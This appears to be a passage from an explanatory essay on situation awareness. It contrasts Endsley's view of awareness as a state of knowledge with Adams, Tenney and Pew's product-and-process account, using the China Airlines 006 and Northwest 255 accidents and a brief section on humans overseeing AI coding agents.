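# Situation awareness as a state of knowledge and situation assessment as a process

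## Two meanings of situation awareness

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's understanding of what is going on in a changing situation and of what will probably happen next. It is a term in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers have applied it to pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and, most recently, programmers who supervise AI agents, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Mica Endsley, an engineer whose definition is the most widely cited, uses the term only for what a person knows at a given moment and calls the activity of finding out situation assessment. Marilyn Adams, Yvette Tenney and Richard Pew use it for both the knowledge and the activity.

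The distinction matters in practice because people look for different evidence depending on which meaning they use. The near-crash of an airliner in 1985 illustrates this.

### The China Airlines upset

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people aboard, was cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, almost ten hours after leaving Taipei. Tenney and colleagues retold what happened next in a 1992 study of pilots' awareness. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the fullest account in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), reconstructing the sequence from the flight data recorder, at times second by second.

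The autopilot was steering and a linked computer was setting the thrust. In light turbulence the speed rose, and the computer pulled all four throttles back. When it advanced them again, at about 10:11:10, three engines sped up. The fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low thrust and flamed out a minute and a half later. An airplane in that condition yaws and rolls toward the dead engine, and a pilot counters this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot on this airplane did not use the rudder. It could respond only by turning the control wheel left, which moves panels on the wings, and only to about 23 degrees.

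| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the airplane | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | about 250 |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left | 243 |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | 225 |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | 221 |

The wheel reached its limit at 10:13:43. Until then, the wings had stayed within a few degrees of level. Afterwards the airplane began to roll right, slowly at first, and passed through wings-level at 10:13:58.

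The captain focused first on the engine and then on the falling airspeed. At about 10:14:30 he released the autopilot from its altitude setting and used a small control to lower the nose. The speed kept dropping, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down by hand. The airplane had already banked 64 degrees. It rolled onto its back, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and lost more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. The captain regained control only after the airplane had dropped out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet. The dive tore large pieces off the tail. Two people suffered serious injuries, and nobody died.

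### Not knowing and not checking

One way to describe the accident is by what the captain did not know. He knew about the engine and the airspeed, but not that the autopilot was using up all its available roll control. He said afterwards that he was aware of a right bank, but the NTSB concluded that he apparently did not know how steep it was. If someone had asked him for the bank angle at 10:14:45, he would presumably have given far too small a number.

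The accident can also be described by what the captain did not do. An airliner's attitude director indicator (ADI) shows its bank against an artificial horizon. On this airplane, the ADI was immediately to the right of the airspeed indicator. The investigators concluded that the captain's usual scan of the instruments broke down and that his eyes stayed on the airspeed. He did not look at the control wheel, which was not part of his regular scan, and he did not have his hands on it. He also did not follow the procedure in his training manual for losing an engine on autopilot, which was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centered and then disengage the autopilot. The official probable cause describes the accident in this second way, citing the captain's preoccupation with a malfunction and "his failure to monitor properly the airplane's flight instruments".

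Situation assessment and situation awareness are distinct, even though the captain's failure to check explains why he did not know. Within seconds, each occurred without the other in the same cockpit. When the horizon line on his ADI swung to the vertical, the captain compared it with the first officer's ADI and the standby instrument, and all three looked alike. This was a sound check and should have shown that the instruments were working, but the crew came to believe that they had failed. The investigators found no evidence of a failure and concluded that both pilots had become spatially disoriented and could not believe what the ADIs displayed. The captain also received knowledge he had not looked for when the first officer told him that the airplane was banking right.

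In this field, the *product* is the knowledge a person holds at a given moment, in this case the captain's idea of the bank angle. The *process* is the activity that produces that knowledge, here scanning and comparing the instruments and listening to the crew. Endsley calls this process situation assessment. In a 1995 passage quoted in Human Factors 101's online guide *Situation awareness*, she separates SA, as "a state of knowledge", from the processes people use to reach it, and notes that those processes vary widely between individuals and settings.

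Endsley divides the knowledge itself into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements, Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting what they will do next. A cyclist who sees a parked car with someone in the driver's seat has Level 1 awareness. If she understands that the driver has just pulled in, she has Level 2. If she expects the door to open as she passes, she has Level 3.

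In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, a 1990 paper from a NASA project, Adams and Pew distinguished the product, a state of knowledge, from the process of acquiring it, but argued that each shapes the other. What a pilot already understands determines what he expects, and therefore what he notices and how easily he makes sense of it. Flight 006 fits the argument well. A captain who assumes the autopilot is holding the wings level has little reason to look at the ADI, and as long as he does not look, nothing makes him question the assumption. The investigators blamed over-reliance on the autopilot, a similar explanation, though they did not describe it in terms of awareness.

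### What the recorders captured

To tell whether an operator's beliefs are wrong, a researcher must score them against *ground truth*, the actual state of the situation. In a related point, Adams and Pew complained that writers used "situational awareness" both for the picture a pilot ought to have and for the one the pilot actually has. They kept the term for the second so that researchers could study the gap between the two.

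The flight data recorder on Flight 006 supplies much of the ground truth, and it contradicts the crew on more than the bank. During the dive, the flight engineer concluded that the other three engines had failed as well. The NTSB found that they had been running throughout. Somebody had reduced them to about idle, so their gauges nearly matched those of the dead engine, and in the thin, cold air they responded slowly when he moved the throttles. The engineer had drawn a reasonable but false inference from the right instruments. The electrical panel could have shown him the mistake, because the airplane still had power that four dead engines could not have supplied. But the panel was two or three feet to his right and slightly behind him, and the forces of the dive had pressed his face against the center pedestal.

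Even this ground truth is partly inferred. The recorder lost data for long stretches of the descent, and the investigators used the movement of the control wheel to work out when the captain disconnected the autopilot.

There is much less evidence about the captain's mind. The cockpit voice recorder held only 30 minutes of tape and had recorded over the upset before anyone switched it off, and nobody was tracking his eyes. The findings that he was unaware of the wheel and that he was staring at the airspeed indicator therefore rest on much the same evidence, namely what the crew said afterwards and what the controls did. The investigators could date the bank angle to the second, but not what the captain knew or where he looked.

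### Why automation made the question pressing

When a pilot flies by hand, the flying is evidence of what the pilot knows. A pilot holding a 747 level with a dead engine must feel, at least through the arms, that the plane tends to roll. With the autopilot engaged, that evidence disappears. For almost three minutes after the engine hung, Flight 006 kept its altitude, its wings stayed close to level and its heading drifted by about four degrees. An examiner grading the captain on those figures would have found little to fault. Until the captain acted, the figures would have been the same whether or not he had noticed the wheel creeping to the left.

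It is hard to tell from performance what people who monitor machines know, because they may do nothing visible for hours, and doing nothing is nearly always correct. The NTSB said that automation had "relegated" the crew "to the role of monitors" for almost the entire flight, and cited research and accident statistics as evidence that people are bad at monitoring. The investigators also considered whether fatigue explained the captain's lapse, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but decided that it did not, mainly because he had been alert to the situation as it developed.

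An operator who has lost touch with a task because automation performs it is *out of the loop*. The investigators wrote that the captain, by leaving the autopilot on, had let himself remain removed from the "control loop". If he had been flying by hand, he would probably have noticed the growing imbalance, because he would have had to make the corrections himself. They added that someone who has been monitoring needs time to work out the state of the airplane before taking over, and the captain took over when there was no time left.

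Pilots were making similar complaints about the next generation of cockpits. Adams and Pew described half a dozen screens replacing as many as 400 gauges and instruments while computers took over many of the crew's functions. One pilot told them that in the old cockpits the workload was high "but you were always aware of what's going on". In their view, the new designs had replaced the work of keeping track of too many things with the work of monitoring functions that the crew no longer performed. They also counted the effort of staying aware as work that competed with a pilot's other tasks.

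Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise the same worry about software in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They apply the aviation vocabulary to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps with little human involvement. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less practiced and informed its operator becomes, and so the less ready to step in. Their position paper uses other people's findings to argue that current agents wear down the abilities people need for oversight.

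Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that their oversight ran from setting limits beforehand, through planning with the agent and watching it work, to reviewing the code at the end. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some developers had started to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is a shortcut in the process of assessment, and it may or may not leave a developer with a false belief about the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that the more taxing developers found monitoring and interruptions, the more they tended to agree that they let code through without fully understanding it. This is a correlation between self-reports, so it cannot establish that the demands caused the approvals. Developers who approve code this way know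 that their understanding is incomplete, whereas the captain of Flight 006 did not know that his was.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), participants worked with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not catch. The last is the hard case, similar to an airplane that still flies level while its autopilot nears the limit of how far it can turn the control wheel. The researchers recorded where participants looked and what they clicked.

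### What turns on the distinction

The choice of meaning affects what a researcher should measure. If SA is knowledge, the natural test is to ask the operator about the situation and score the answers against ground truth. If SA also includes the activity of assessment, the researcher also needs a record of that activity, such as eye movements, requests for information or speech. Neither kind of data can replace the other. On Flight 006, for example, an eye tracker would have shown that the captain compared three ADIs, but not that he did not believe them.

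The choice of meaning affects what counts as a failure. Until about 10:14, the captain could have assumed that the wings were nearly level and been right, whether or not he had looked. Someone who scores only knowledge of the bank finds no fault with him up to that point, but someone who scores the process of assessing it may, because he was relying on an autopilot that he was not checking. The flight engineer looked and reasoned but got it wrong. How far that counts against him depends on whether the standard is a true belief or a competent effort to form one.

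The distinction also affects how to judge an overseer, the person responsible for monitoring an automated system and stepping in when needed. The NTSB held that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the upset, and pointed out that the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that week without further incident. It also accepted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. These findings can both be true, but the first supports blaming the crew and the second counts against it. A person can hardly be at fault for not knowing what the equipment concealed, unless he ought to have made a check that would have revealed it. The ADI displayed a right bank for the last 52 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The control wheel had shown signs of the problem almost a minute before that, but he did not routinely look there.

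## Endsley's definition of awareness as a state of knowledge

Endsley's three-level definition of SA dates from 1988 and covers the elements of an environment "within a volume of time and space". She explicitly separated SA from situation assessment in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She developed the argument in *Theoretical Underpinnings of Situation Awareness* (2000), a chapter that reviews competing accounts, and defended her model against critics in 2015.

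### What the definition leaves out

In Endsley's sense, an air traffic controller's SA consists of such things as where two aircraft are, how quickly they are converging and when their paths will cross. Endsley excludes rules, procedures and other fairly fixed knowledge, such as how far apart the aircraft must stay, even when a decision depends heavily on it, so most of what an expert knows is not SA. The relevant elements depend on the job, so a pilot and a controller dealing with the same traffic need to know different things.

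Endsley stresses that people build up this state of knowledge over time, and that much of it is about time, such as how fast something is changing and how long an operator has before it matters.

She also insists that SA is something a person has. Operators often leave themselves reminders, as when a controller who tracks flights with paper strips pushes one out of line to mark a problem. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley agreed that such habits help people keep up, but wrote that "these work methods and cues do not constitute SA". On her view, a controller who has forgotten the problem is unaware of it until he notices the strip. Likewise, a warning in an automated system's log does not make an overseer who has not read it more aware.

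### Four controllers and one freighter

Endsley argues for separating the knowledge from the process of acquiring it mainly because neither can be reliably inferred from the other. People can reach the same knowledge by different processes, and they can gather the same information but end up with different knowledge.

Four controllers, each working alone in a simulator, face the same traffic. A heavily loaded freighter is climbing through 27,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. In six minutes it will cross the path of an airliner cruising at 33,000 feet, and the two must then be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.

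Ana and Ben look at the same radar labels, in the same order and for the same length of time. Ana assumes that the freighter will keep climbing at its present rate of 1,500 feet a minute. That is 9,000 feet in six minutes, so she expects it to be at 36,000 feet, safely above the airliner. Ben knows that heavy freighters climb more slowly as the air gets thinner. He correctly expects an average of 1,000 feet a minute, which puts the freighter at exactly 33,000 feet. Ana and Ben have different *mental models*, meaning stored understandings of how a kind of system behaves.

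Carla and Dev reach the same conclusion as Ben in different ways. Carla has repeatedly checked the freighter's label and noticed that the aircraft is climbing more slowly. Dev has hardly looked at the label. He radioed the pilot to ask when the freighter would reach 33,000 feet, and the pilot said in about six minutes.

| Controller | Method | Freighter's expected altitude at the crossing | Expects a conflict |
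|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reads the radar labels | 36,000 feet | No |
| Ben | Reads the labels exactly as Ana does | 33,000 feet | Yes |
| Carla | Rechecks the freighter's label many times | 33,000 feet | Yes |
| Dev | Asks the pilot | 33,000 feet | Yes |

A researcher with only the eye-movement records would group Ana with Ben and might worry about Dev. One who only asked the four about the crossing would group Ben, Carla and Dev together and would not know how any of them found out. Endsley concludes that records of assessment are useful for studying how people acquire information but give only partial and indirect evidence of their SA.

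This argument is about what can happen, so one case of each kind is enough to support it. How often process and knowledge fail to correspond in real work is an empirical question. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) proposes a model that predicts people's SA from their eye movements while they perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) with augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on what the wearer sees. Endsley's argument does not rule this out, since eye movements may predict knowledge quite well in one task among people with similar training. But researchers have to measure the knowledge separately to establish the link, and a prediction based on gaze alone would still give Ana and Ben the same score.

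A lack of evidence that a controller assessed the situation can count heavily against the claim that the controller's knowledge is current, even though evidence of looking does little to prove understanding. If a controller has neither looked at the freighter's label nor heard anything about its altitude, a correct answer about the altitude can only be a guess or an estimate from older information.

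The half of the argument about Ana and Ben has a weak point. They followed the same process only if "process" means taking in information. The usual description of situation assessment also includes interpreting that information, and they did this differently, because Ana multiplied by 1,500 and Ben by 1,000. The example therefore shows that two people can look in identical ways and end up with different knowledge, which matters to someone using an eye tracker, but it does not show that this can happen when they do all the same mental work. The half about Carla and Dev does not have this problem, because their methods differ on any description and their answers match.

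Effort is also a poor guide to how much a person knows. In the 1995 article, Endsley argued that SA and workload can vary independently over a wide range. Carla works hard and knows what is going on, while Dev knows as much with little effort because the pilot gave him the answer directly. A third controller might work frantically and still lose track. In Endsley's remaining combination, low workload with low awareness, a person has little idea of what is happening and is not trying to find out, perhaps because they are inattentive or bored. An overseer on a quiet shift is particularly at risk of this.

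### Knowledge, decision and performance

Endsley also separates SA from the decisions people make with it and from how well they carry those decisions out. Ben might understand the conflict perfectly but order too small a turn because he was poorly trained in judging turns. Or he might choose the right turn but misspeak and give it to the wrong aircraft. Ana's mistake might cause no harm if the freighter's pilot happened to ask to level off early. Each of these outcomes would mislead someone who used it to judge what the controller knew.

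Endsley had seen something similar in her research on simulated air combat. She reported in 1995 that better SA was associated with better performance only among participants who had the technical and operational skill to use it. Poor SA did not always lead to poor performance, because participants who realized they were missing something could change their behavior to reduce the risk.

People can also act correctly with very little awareness. A driver on a familiar route may stop at every stop sign almost automatically and remember none of them afterwards. Endsley noted that this is dangerous because many regular drivers go straight past a new stop sign. An observer watching their earlier trips would have seen no evidence of the problem.

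For these reasons, Endsley holds that good SA raises the chance of good performance but that no level of SA guarantees it. A designer therefore cannot look up how much awareness is "enough" for safety, but can compare two displays or two procedures and choose the one that leaves people better informed.

An outcome may reveal little about situation awareness (SA) even when SA matters a great deal. As a hypothetical example, suppose a controller handles 1,000 potential conflicts, 900 with good SA and 100 with poor SA, and that 5% go wrong when SA is good and 20% when it is poor.

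| | Cases | Go wrong | Go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good SA | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Poor SA | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 935 |

Poor SA makes a bad outcome four times as likely, but the controller understood the situation in 45 of the 65 bad outcomes (about 69%). Good outcomes are even less informative. An examiner would put the chance of poor SA at 10% before seeing the result, and a success lowers it only to 80 in 935, or about 8.6%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is common wherever awareness is normally good and most mistakes do no harm.

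Endsley's accident figures also support separating knowledge from decisions, although they need careful interpretation. In one analysis cited in her 2000 chapter, 26.6% of aircraft accidents involved poor decisions by crews who apparently had adequate SA for the decision. A figure from *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, her talk that same year to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, seems to conflict with this. In a review of major airlines from 1989 to 1992, SA was a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error.

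The two percentages add up to more than 100, so if they describe the same set of accidents, some accidents must fall under both. For example, a crew can misunderstand the weather and also make a bad decision about fuel, even though it understands the fuel situation. Readers therefore cannot treat the 26.6% as the share of accidents in which SA was irrelevant. Both figures also depend on an analyst's judgement, after the event, of what a crew knew. The word "apparently" matters because an investigator may find it hard to tell whether a crew that made a bad decision knew the facts or had only been told them. One way of classifying such errors is based on Endsley's three levels.

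In the talk, Endsley described awareness as driving decisions and decisions as driving performance, and recommended improving awareness to improve the other two. This advice is reasonable if the link is probabilistic, but it would be a poor basis for assuming that poor awareness must have caused any bad performance.

The line between knowing and deciding is less clear for experts. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, found that experienced people often recognize a type of situation and know at once what to do, without comparing options. Endsley agrees that awareness and decision are closely linked in such cases. She claims only that they *can* separate, as when a crew recognizes the danger but carries on because of pressure from colleagues or an employer. A researcher who treats awareness and decision as the same thing cannot describe that crew's mistake.

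### How knowledge directs the next search

Endsley defines the state of knowledge separately from the process of assessment, but her model contains a loop in which each affects the other.

Ben's next few minutes illustrate it. His goal is to keep the aircraft apart. This brings to mind what he knows about heavy freighters, so he knows to watch the rate of climb. He checks the label and finds the freighter lower than it would be at a steady 1,500 feet a minute. Now surer of the conflict, he looks for clear sky to turn the freighter into, which he had no reason to do earlier. When he gives the order, the traffic changes, and he has a new situation to assess.

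Things that stand out also guide the search, even when they are unrelated to the current goal. If another aircraft signals an emergency and its label starts to flash, Ben will probably look at it whatever he was doing, and he may drop his original goal for a more urgent one. Endsley describes people as switching between pursuing goals and reacting to what stands out. They need both to notice emergencies while still directing their own search.

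Ana's error shows that the same loop can do harm. Because she expects 3,000 feet of clearance, she has little reason to look at the freighter again, which makes her less likely to discover that she is wrong. The same may have happened to the captain of Flight 006.

Some critics have called the model static. Endsley replied in 2015 that it includes a "dynamic feedback loop for gathering information and acting on the environment". The loop is compatible with her definition because a state can result from a process and influence it without being a process itself. A bank balance, for example, depends on past payments and affects which payments the owner makes next, but it is not a payment. Endsley can therefore accept Adams and Pew's observation that product and process shape each other. She and they still disagree about which of the two the term should cover, because facts about cause and effect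 do not settle that question.

The loop limits what a researcher can learn from a single test of knowledge. If someone had asked Ana and Ben only for the freighter's present altitude, both would have answered 27,000 feet. They differ in what they expect, and therefore in what they will check next. Endsley's definition captures this difference because it includes projection, but a researcher who asked only Level 1 questions would miss it.

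### Whether the three levels name activities

Endsley's names for her levels, "perception", "comprehension" and "projection", are ambiguous. Each can mean something a person does or the result of doing it, just as "translation" can mean the work of translating or the finished text. In their 1992 study, Tenney and colleagues read the 1988 definition as emphasizing process. This was a fair reading at the time, since Endsley had not yet published the 1995 article in which she explicitly calls SA a state.

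The ambiguity persisted after 1995. *Will You Be Aware?* uses Endsley's model and describes Level 1 as "the detection and recognition" of relevant elements and Level 2 as "the integration of Level 1 elements into a coherent understanding". Both descriptions name processes, and the second also includes the product, a coherent understanding.

In her 2015 article, Endsley responds to what she considers fallacies about her work. She says that her model has always covered both the process, which she calls situation assessment, and the knowledge that results from it. She also denies that the levels are a fixed series of steps. A person may reach a higher level without complete information at a lower one, and may then use the higher level to fill in the gap. Suppose the freighter's label vanishes from Ben's screen for a minute. He can still estimate the freighter's present altitude, a Level 1 fact,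 from its last known altitude and how he expects it to climb.

The reply that the levels are not linear stages is correct, but it does not answer the objection, which was about what kind of thing the levels are and not about their order. Activities can also happen in any order. For example, a cook may taste, stir and season in no fixed sequence, and these are still things the cook does.

A better defense is to rewrite each level as a belief. At Level 1, Ben believes that the freighter is passing 27,000 feet. At Level 2, he believes that its climb brings it into conflict with the airliner, and at Level 3, that both will be at 33,000 feet in six minutes. Unlike an act of looking, each of these beliefs can be true or false. Endsley designed her freeze-probe test (SAGAT) to compare SA with ground truth, so she needs the levels to be contents of knowledge. On this reading the definition is consistent,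 although its wording is still easy to misread.

Christopher Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, a short comment on Endsley's article, strongly endorsed the usefulness of SA and agreed with her identification of the fallacies. This is valuable support from a leading researcher on attention, but it adds no argument about what the levels are. He discussed three other matters: how SA differs from decision, choice and action; how long-term memory differs from working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment; and the importance and difficulties of Level 3. Endsley's statements and his endorsement settle what she means by SA, but other researchers need not use the term in the same way.

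The idea of SA as knowledge is also hardest to defend at Level 3, where Wickens raised his problem, because there is no ground truth about the future when the question is asked. Suppose that, two minutes after Ben forecasts a conflict, the freighter develops a fault and its pilot levels off at 29,000 feet, so no conflict occurs. Scored against what happened, Ben did worse than Ana, who correctly expected no conflict. Scored against what a competent controller would have expected from the information available, he was right and she was wrong. Most people would want to use the second standard, but a researcher who adopts it is judging how well Ben worked out his answer as well as the answer itself.

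## Adams, Tenney and Pew's account of awareness as both product and process

Adams, Tenney and Pew, like Endsley, wanted a way to measure what operators know, but they ended up with a definition of SA that also covers the process of finding out. The two positions are closer than they seem when presented, as they often are, as a dispute between a camp for knowledge and a camp for activity. That account also omits a change in how Adams and her colleagues used the term SA between 1990 and 1995.

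### From working knowledge to a wider term

Adams and Pew worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts. Their 1990 paper is mostly about the process by which a pilot comes to understand a situation, but their stated goal was to assess and improve the product, "having the right kind of information in one's head when needed". They argued that to improve what pilots know, researchers must understand the mental work that produces the knowledge and the limits on that work.

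Their vocabulary in 1990 was close to Endsley's. They made it a rule to use "situational awareness" only for a pilot's actual working knowledge, and they wrote of the process of *achieving* awareness, much as she writes of situation assessment. They meant the rule mainly to stop writers from using the term for what a pilot ought to know, so it doesn't show that they had considered the later argument and sided with her. Still, someone who had read only this paper would probably think they agreed with her.

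In a 1992 report for NASA, Tenney, Adams, Pew and two colleagues applied the theory to measuring situation awareness. They proposed flight scenarios to strain a pilot's attention and tasks to probe the mental processes involved.

The wider definition appears in Adams, Tenney and Pew's *Situation Awareness and the Cognitive Management of Complex Systems* (1995), which *Human Factors* published in the same special issue as Endsley's theory. The field had no settled definition of SA. Uhlarik and Comerford's *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (2002) cites a finding that the nine articles in that issue defined SA in nine different ways.

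### Awareness as the state of a cycle

Adams, Tenney and Pew built their 1995 definition on the perceptual cycle, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976. The cycle has three elements. The *object* is the information available in the environment. The *schema* is a person's organized knowledge of that kind of situation, acquired through training and experience. *Exploration* is the person's search of the environment. People use a schema to decide where to look, and the information they sample changes the schema. The cycle has no fixed beginning or end.

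Uhlarik and Comerford give the example of a pilot on a familiar route who sees a river and remembers that there may be dangerous terrain ahead. He looks north and sees a mountain. If it is a threat, he keeps watching it, and if not, he turns to something else, such as his instruments.

As a product, SA is the state of the currently active schema. When the pilot has seen the river but not yet the mountain, that state is his expectation of high ground to the north. As a process, SA is the state of the whole cycle at that moment, which includes both this expectation and the fact that he has turned to look and has not yet seen anything.

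Suppose another pilot flies the same route, sees the same river and also expects high ground, but a flight attendant calls her just then and she answers without looking north. At that moment the two pilots have the same product, because they believe the same things, but their cycles are in different states, because the first pilot is about to find out whether the mountain is in the way and she is not. In half a minute they will probably know different things as well.

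Calling the state of a cycle a process is a little odd, since a state is a snapshot and a process takes time. The definition makes more sense as a claim about how much the snapshot should include. The state of a soccer match, for example, includes the score, which team has the ball, and where the ball is. Someone who knows only the score knows something important but has little idea what is about to happen.

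Endsley treats knowledge as the output of assessment, whereas Adams, Tenney and Pew treat it as one component of the perceptual cycle, so the product is part of the process. By their definition, a researcher who learns everything a pilot believes has measured only part of the pilot's awareness.

### Why keeping track competes with other work

Psychologists traditionally put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items. Yet a pilot who hears an unexpected noise may need to consider the phase of flight, recent events, the condition of the airplane and several procedures. Adams and Pew explained this by pointing out that the items in memory experiments are usually unrelated and often meaningless, while the facts in familiar work are so closely connected that thinking of one brings others to mind.

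Adams, Tenney and Pew borrowed a more detailed mechanism from a theory of reading by the psychologists Anthony Sanford and Simon Garrod. A reader halfway through a novel does not consciously think about the whole plot, but can follow a reference to a character in the current scene much more easily than a reference to one from an early chapter. Sanford and Garrod explained such differences by dividing memory according to how readily a person can use its contents. The table applies their scheme to a pilot who is landing and tracking the glideslope, the correct descent path to the runway.

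| Part of memory | What it holds | What the pilot can readily take in |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit focus | A few pointers to whatever he is thinking about now | A drift away from the glideslope, which he notices at once |
| Implicit focus | The full picture of the present situation, to which those pointers belong | A change in engine noise that does not fit a landing, which he notices quickly |
| Latent memory | What he learned or used earlier in the flight, and his general knowledge | Very little without effort or a strong reminder, so a radio message about something unrelated may not register |

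In 1990, Adams and Pew applied this scheme to cockpit work in general. Uhlarik and Comerford say that by 1995 Adams, Tenney and Pew used the simple cycle for ordinary conditions and added the divisions of memory for emergencies and other demanding situations. They identified implicit focus with the whole active schema, some of which is also in explicit focus, so awareness as a product includes more than conscious thought. A pilot who is not thinking about the engines, but would notice at once if they sounded wrong, has some awareness of them. This awareness comes in degrees, because he can bring some facts to mind faster than others, and a test scored only for right and wrong answers would not measure this difference.

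The theory implies that staying aware uses attention. Adams and Pew held that people can think carefully about only one thing at a time. To decide whether an event matters, a pilot has to bring the relevant knowledge into explicit focus, which displaces what was there. He must then return to the interrupted task, work out where he left off, and perhaps repeat a step. Taking a long time to interpret the event disrupts the task more and may cause him to miss other information, but hurrying makes him more likely to misjudge what the event means or how urgent it is.

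Meanwhile, the pilot has to remember the tasks that are waiting, put them in order and reorder them as conditions change, which takes mental effort too. When two tasks become urgent together, he may have to look for a compromise that protects the flight as a whole. Adams and Pew pointed out that choosing well takes the most work when the pilot has the least time for it.

For designers, this means that an extra alert has a drawback even when it is accurate and useful, because the pilot has to stop and interpret it.

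The argument is plausible, but in 1990 it rested on limited evidence. Writers choose what to include in a text and arrange it in a sensible order, whereas events in a cockpit arrive in any order and many do not matter. Adams and Pew acknowledged this difference and said the theory would need substantial modification. They reported no experiments of their own, but cited some in which people who divided their attention between two simple signals detected them less well or had less time for each. They also noted that there was little research on people doing more than two tasks, or on complex tasks done together.

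### The Detroit takeoff accident

Their main example was the crash of Northwest Airlines Flight 255, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 that took off from Detroit for Phoenix on August 16, 1987. Its flaps and slats, which extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed, were still retracted. The airplane barely climbed, struck a light pole beyond the runway and crashed. Of the 155 people aboard, only a four-year-old child survived, and two people on the ground died.

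According to Adams and Pew, the crew began the preflight checklist properly, but air traffic control interrupted them before they had verified the flaps. They could still have returned to the list, but other matters took up their attention. They were confused about which taxiway to use, the airport had just changed the direction of its runways, and they received the weather and runway conditions only while taxiing. Controllers had also warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an airplane's lift. When the airplane performed badly on takeoff, the crew attributed this to windshear and responded accordingly. Adams and Pew wrote that, with proper handling, the airplane could have become airborne even without flaps.

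The memory theory links the omission to the misreading. The flap check should have stayed among the pending tasks, but each new problem took up room in explicit focus, and nothing reminded the pilots of the check. Controllers had just mentioned windshear, so it came to mind easily, and the pilots wrongly took it as the explanation for the airplane's behavior.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) shows how much the crew had to deal with in the ten minutes before takeoff.

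| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:34:50 | A controller clears the flight to taxi, tells the crew to expect runway 3 Center and asks whether they have the latest recorded airport information. They answer that they do, although they do not. |
| 8:35:43 | The controller gives further directions and a new radio frequency. The first officer repeats the directions but does not change frequency. |
| 8:35:55 | The first officer tells the captain that he is leaving one of the radios to get the new recording. |
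| 8:37:08 | The captain asks whether they can use runway 3 Center, the shortest of the three available. The first officer looks up the weight limits. |
| During the taxi | The captain misses a turn. Controllers give a new route, repeat the frequency and mention windshear alerts. |
| 8:44:04 | The flight receives clearance for takeoff. |
| 8:45:05 | The stall warning begins, about seven seconds after the first officer's call to raise the nose. |

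The weight limits the first officer looked up assumed flaps at 11 degrees. The flap setting was therefore part of a calculation he made about seven minutes before takeoff, yet neither pilot later checked the flaps. In the theory's terms, he had reason to think of the setting as a condition for using the chart, and thinking of it that way need not have reminded him of a task still to do.

The NTSB differs from Adams and Pew on the checklist. The crew completed the portion for use before starting the engines. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to then use the taxi checklist, which they should have used to confirm the flap and slat settings. The break may therefore have come between two lists rather than in the middle of one. This would fit another of Adams and Pew's ideas, that a person's attention is easiest to capture between finishing one goal and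 starting the next. Pilots who have just completed a list may not remember that something is unfinished, as they might if they had stopped halfway through.

Adams and Pew also left out a contributing cause. The system meant to warn the crew if they tried to take off without the proper settings had no electrical power, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Competition for attention may explain why the crew forgot the flaps, but not why they got no warning during the takeoff roll.

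The claim about windshear is the least certain part of the story, though Adams and Pew state it as fact. Both pilots died, so any account of how they understood the symptoms is an inference from the recordings and from how they flew.

The investigators also collected testimony that illustrates the power of expectation, although Adams and Pew did not use it. A Northwest first officer in the airplane directly behind Flight 255 said that its flaps were extended, "which is normal". Another, whose airplane was about 150 feet from the runway, testified that both flaps and slats were extended. Neither could say how far they were extended. They probably remembered what a departing DC-9 usually looks like. Their testimony fits Neisser's view that people perceive using what they already know.

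### Ideal and actual awareness

Adams and Pew defined the ideal as the externally available information and the mental model that a pilot should use or, in an accident analysis, should have used. The actual is what the pilot does use. They based their rule about the term partly on the view, which Endsley shares, that awareness belongs to people and not to the environment.

Their other reason was that a person's active knowledge at any moment is only a small part of everything the person knows. It shifts with attention and affects what the person is likely to notice and how they will interpret it. The pilots of Flight 255 must have known that a DC-9 normally takes off with its flaps extended, and they would have said so if asked in a classroom. An investigator needs to ask whether this knowledge was active at 8:44 that evening, and cannot ask this clearly if "awareness" means everything the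 pilots had learned or everything they should have been thinking about.

The ideal includes only information that was available, so it differs from ground truth. It included the position of the flaps, which the crew could have checked, but it included the loss of power to the warning system only if they had some way to notice it. A designer has to give pilots better information to close the gap between ground truth and the ideal, and has to fit that information to the limits of their attention to bring their actual awareness closer to the ideal.

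### What the two sides still disagree about

Endsley criticizes the account for neglecting goals. In her own model, goals help determine what a person looks for and what the information means. The criticism is fair to the perceptual cycle as Uhlarik and Comerford present it, which includes an object, a schema and exploration but no goal. A pilot who knows how to land at two airports may look for only the one he wants to reach, which is a reason not to count goals as part of the schema.

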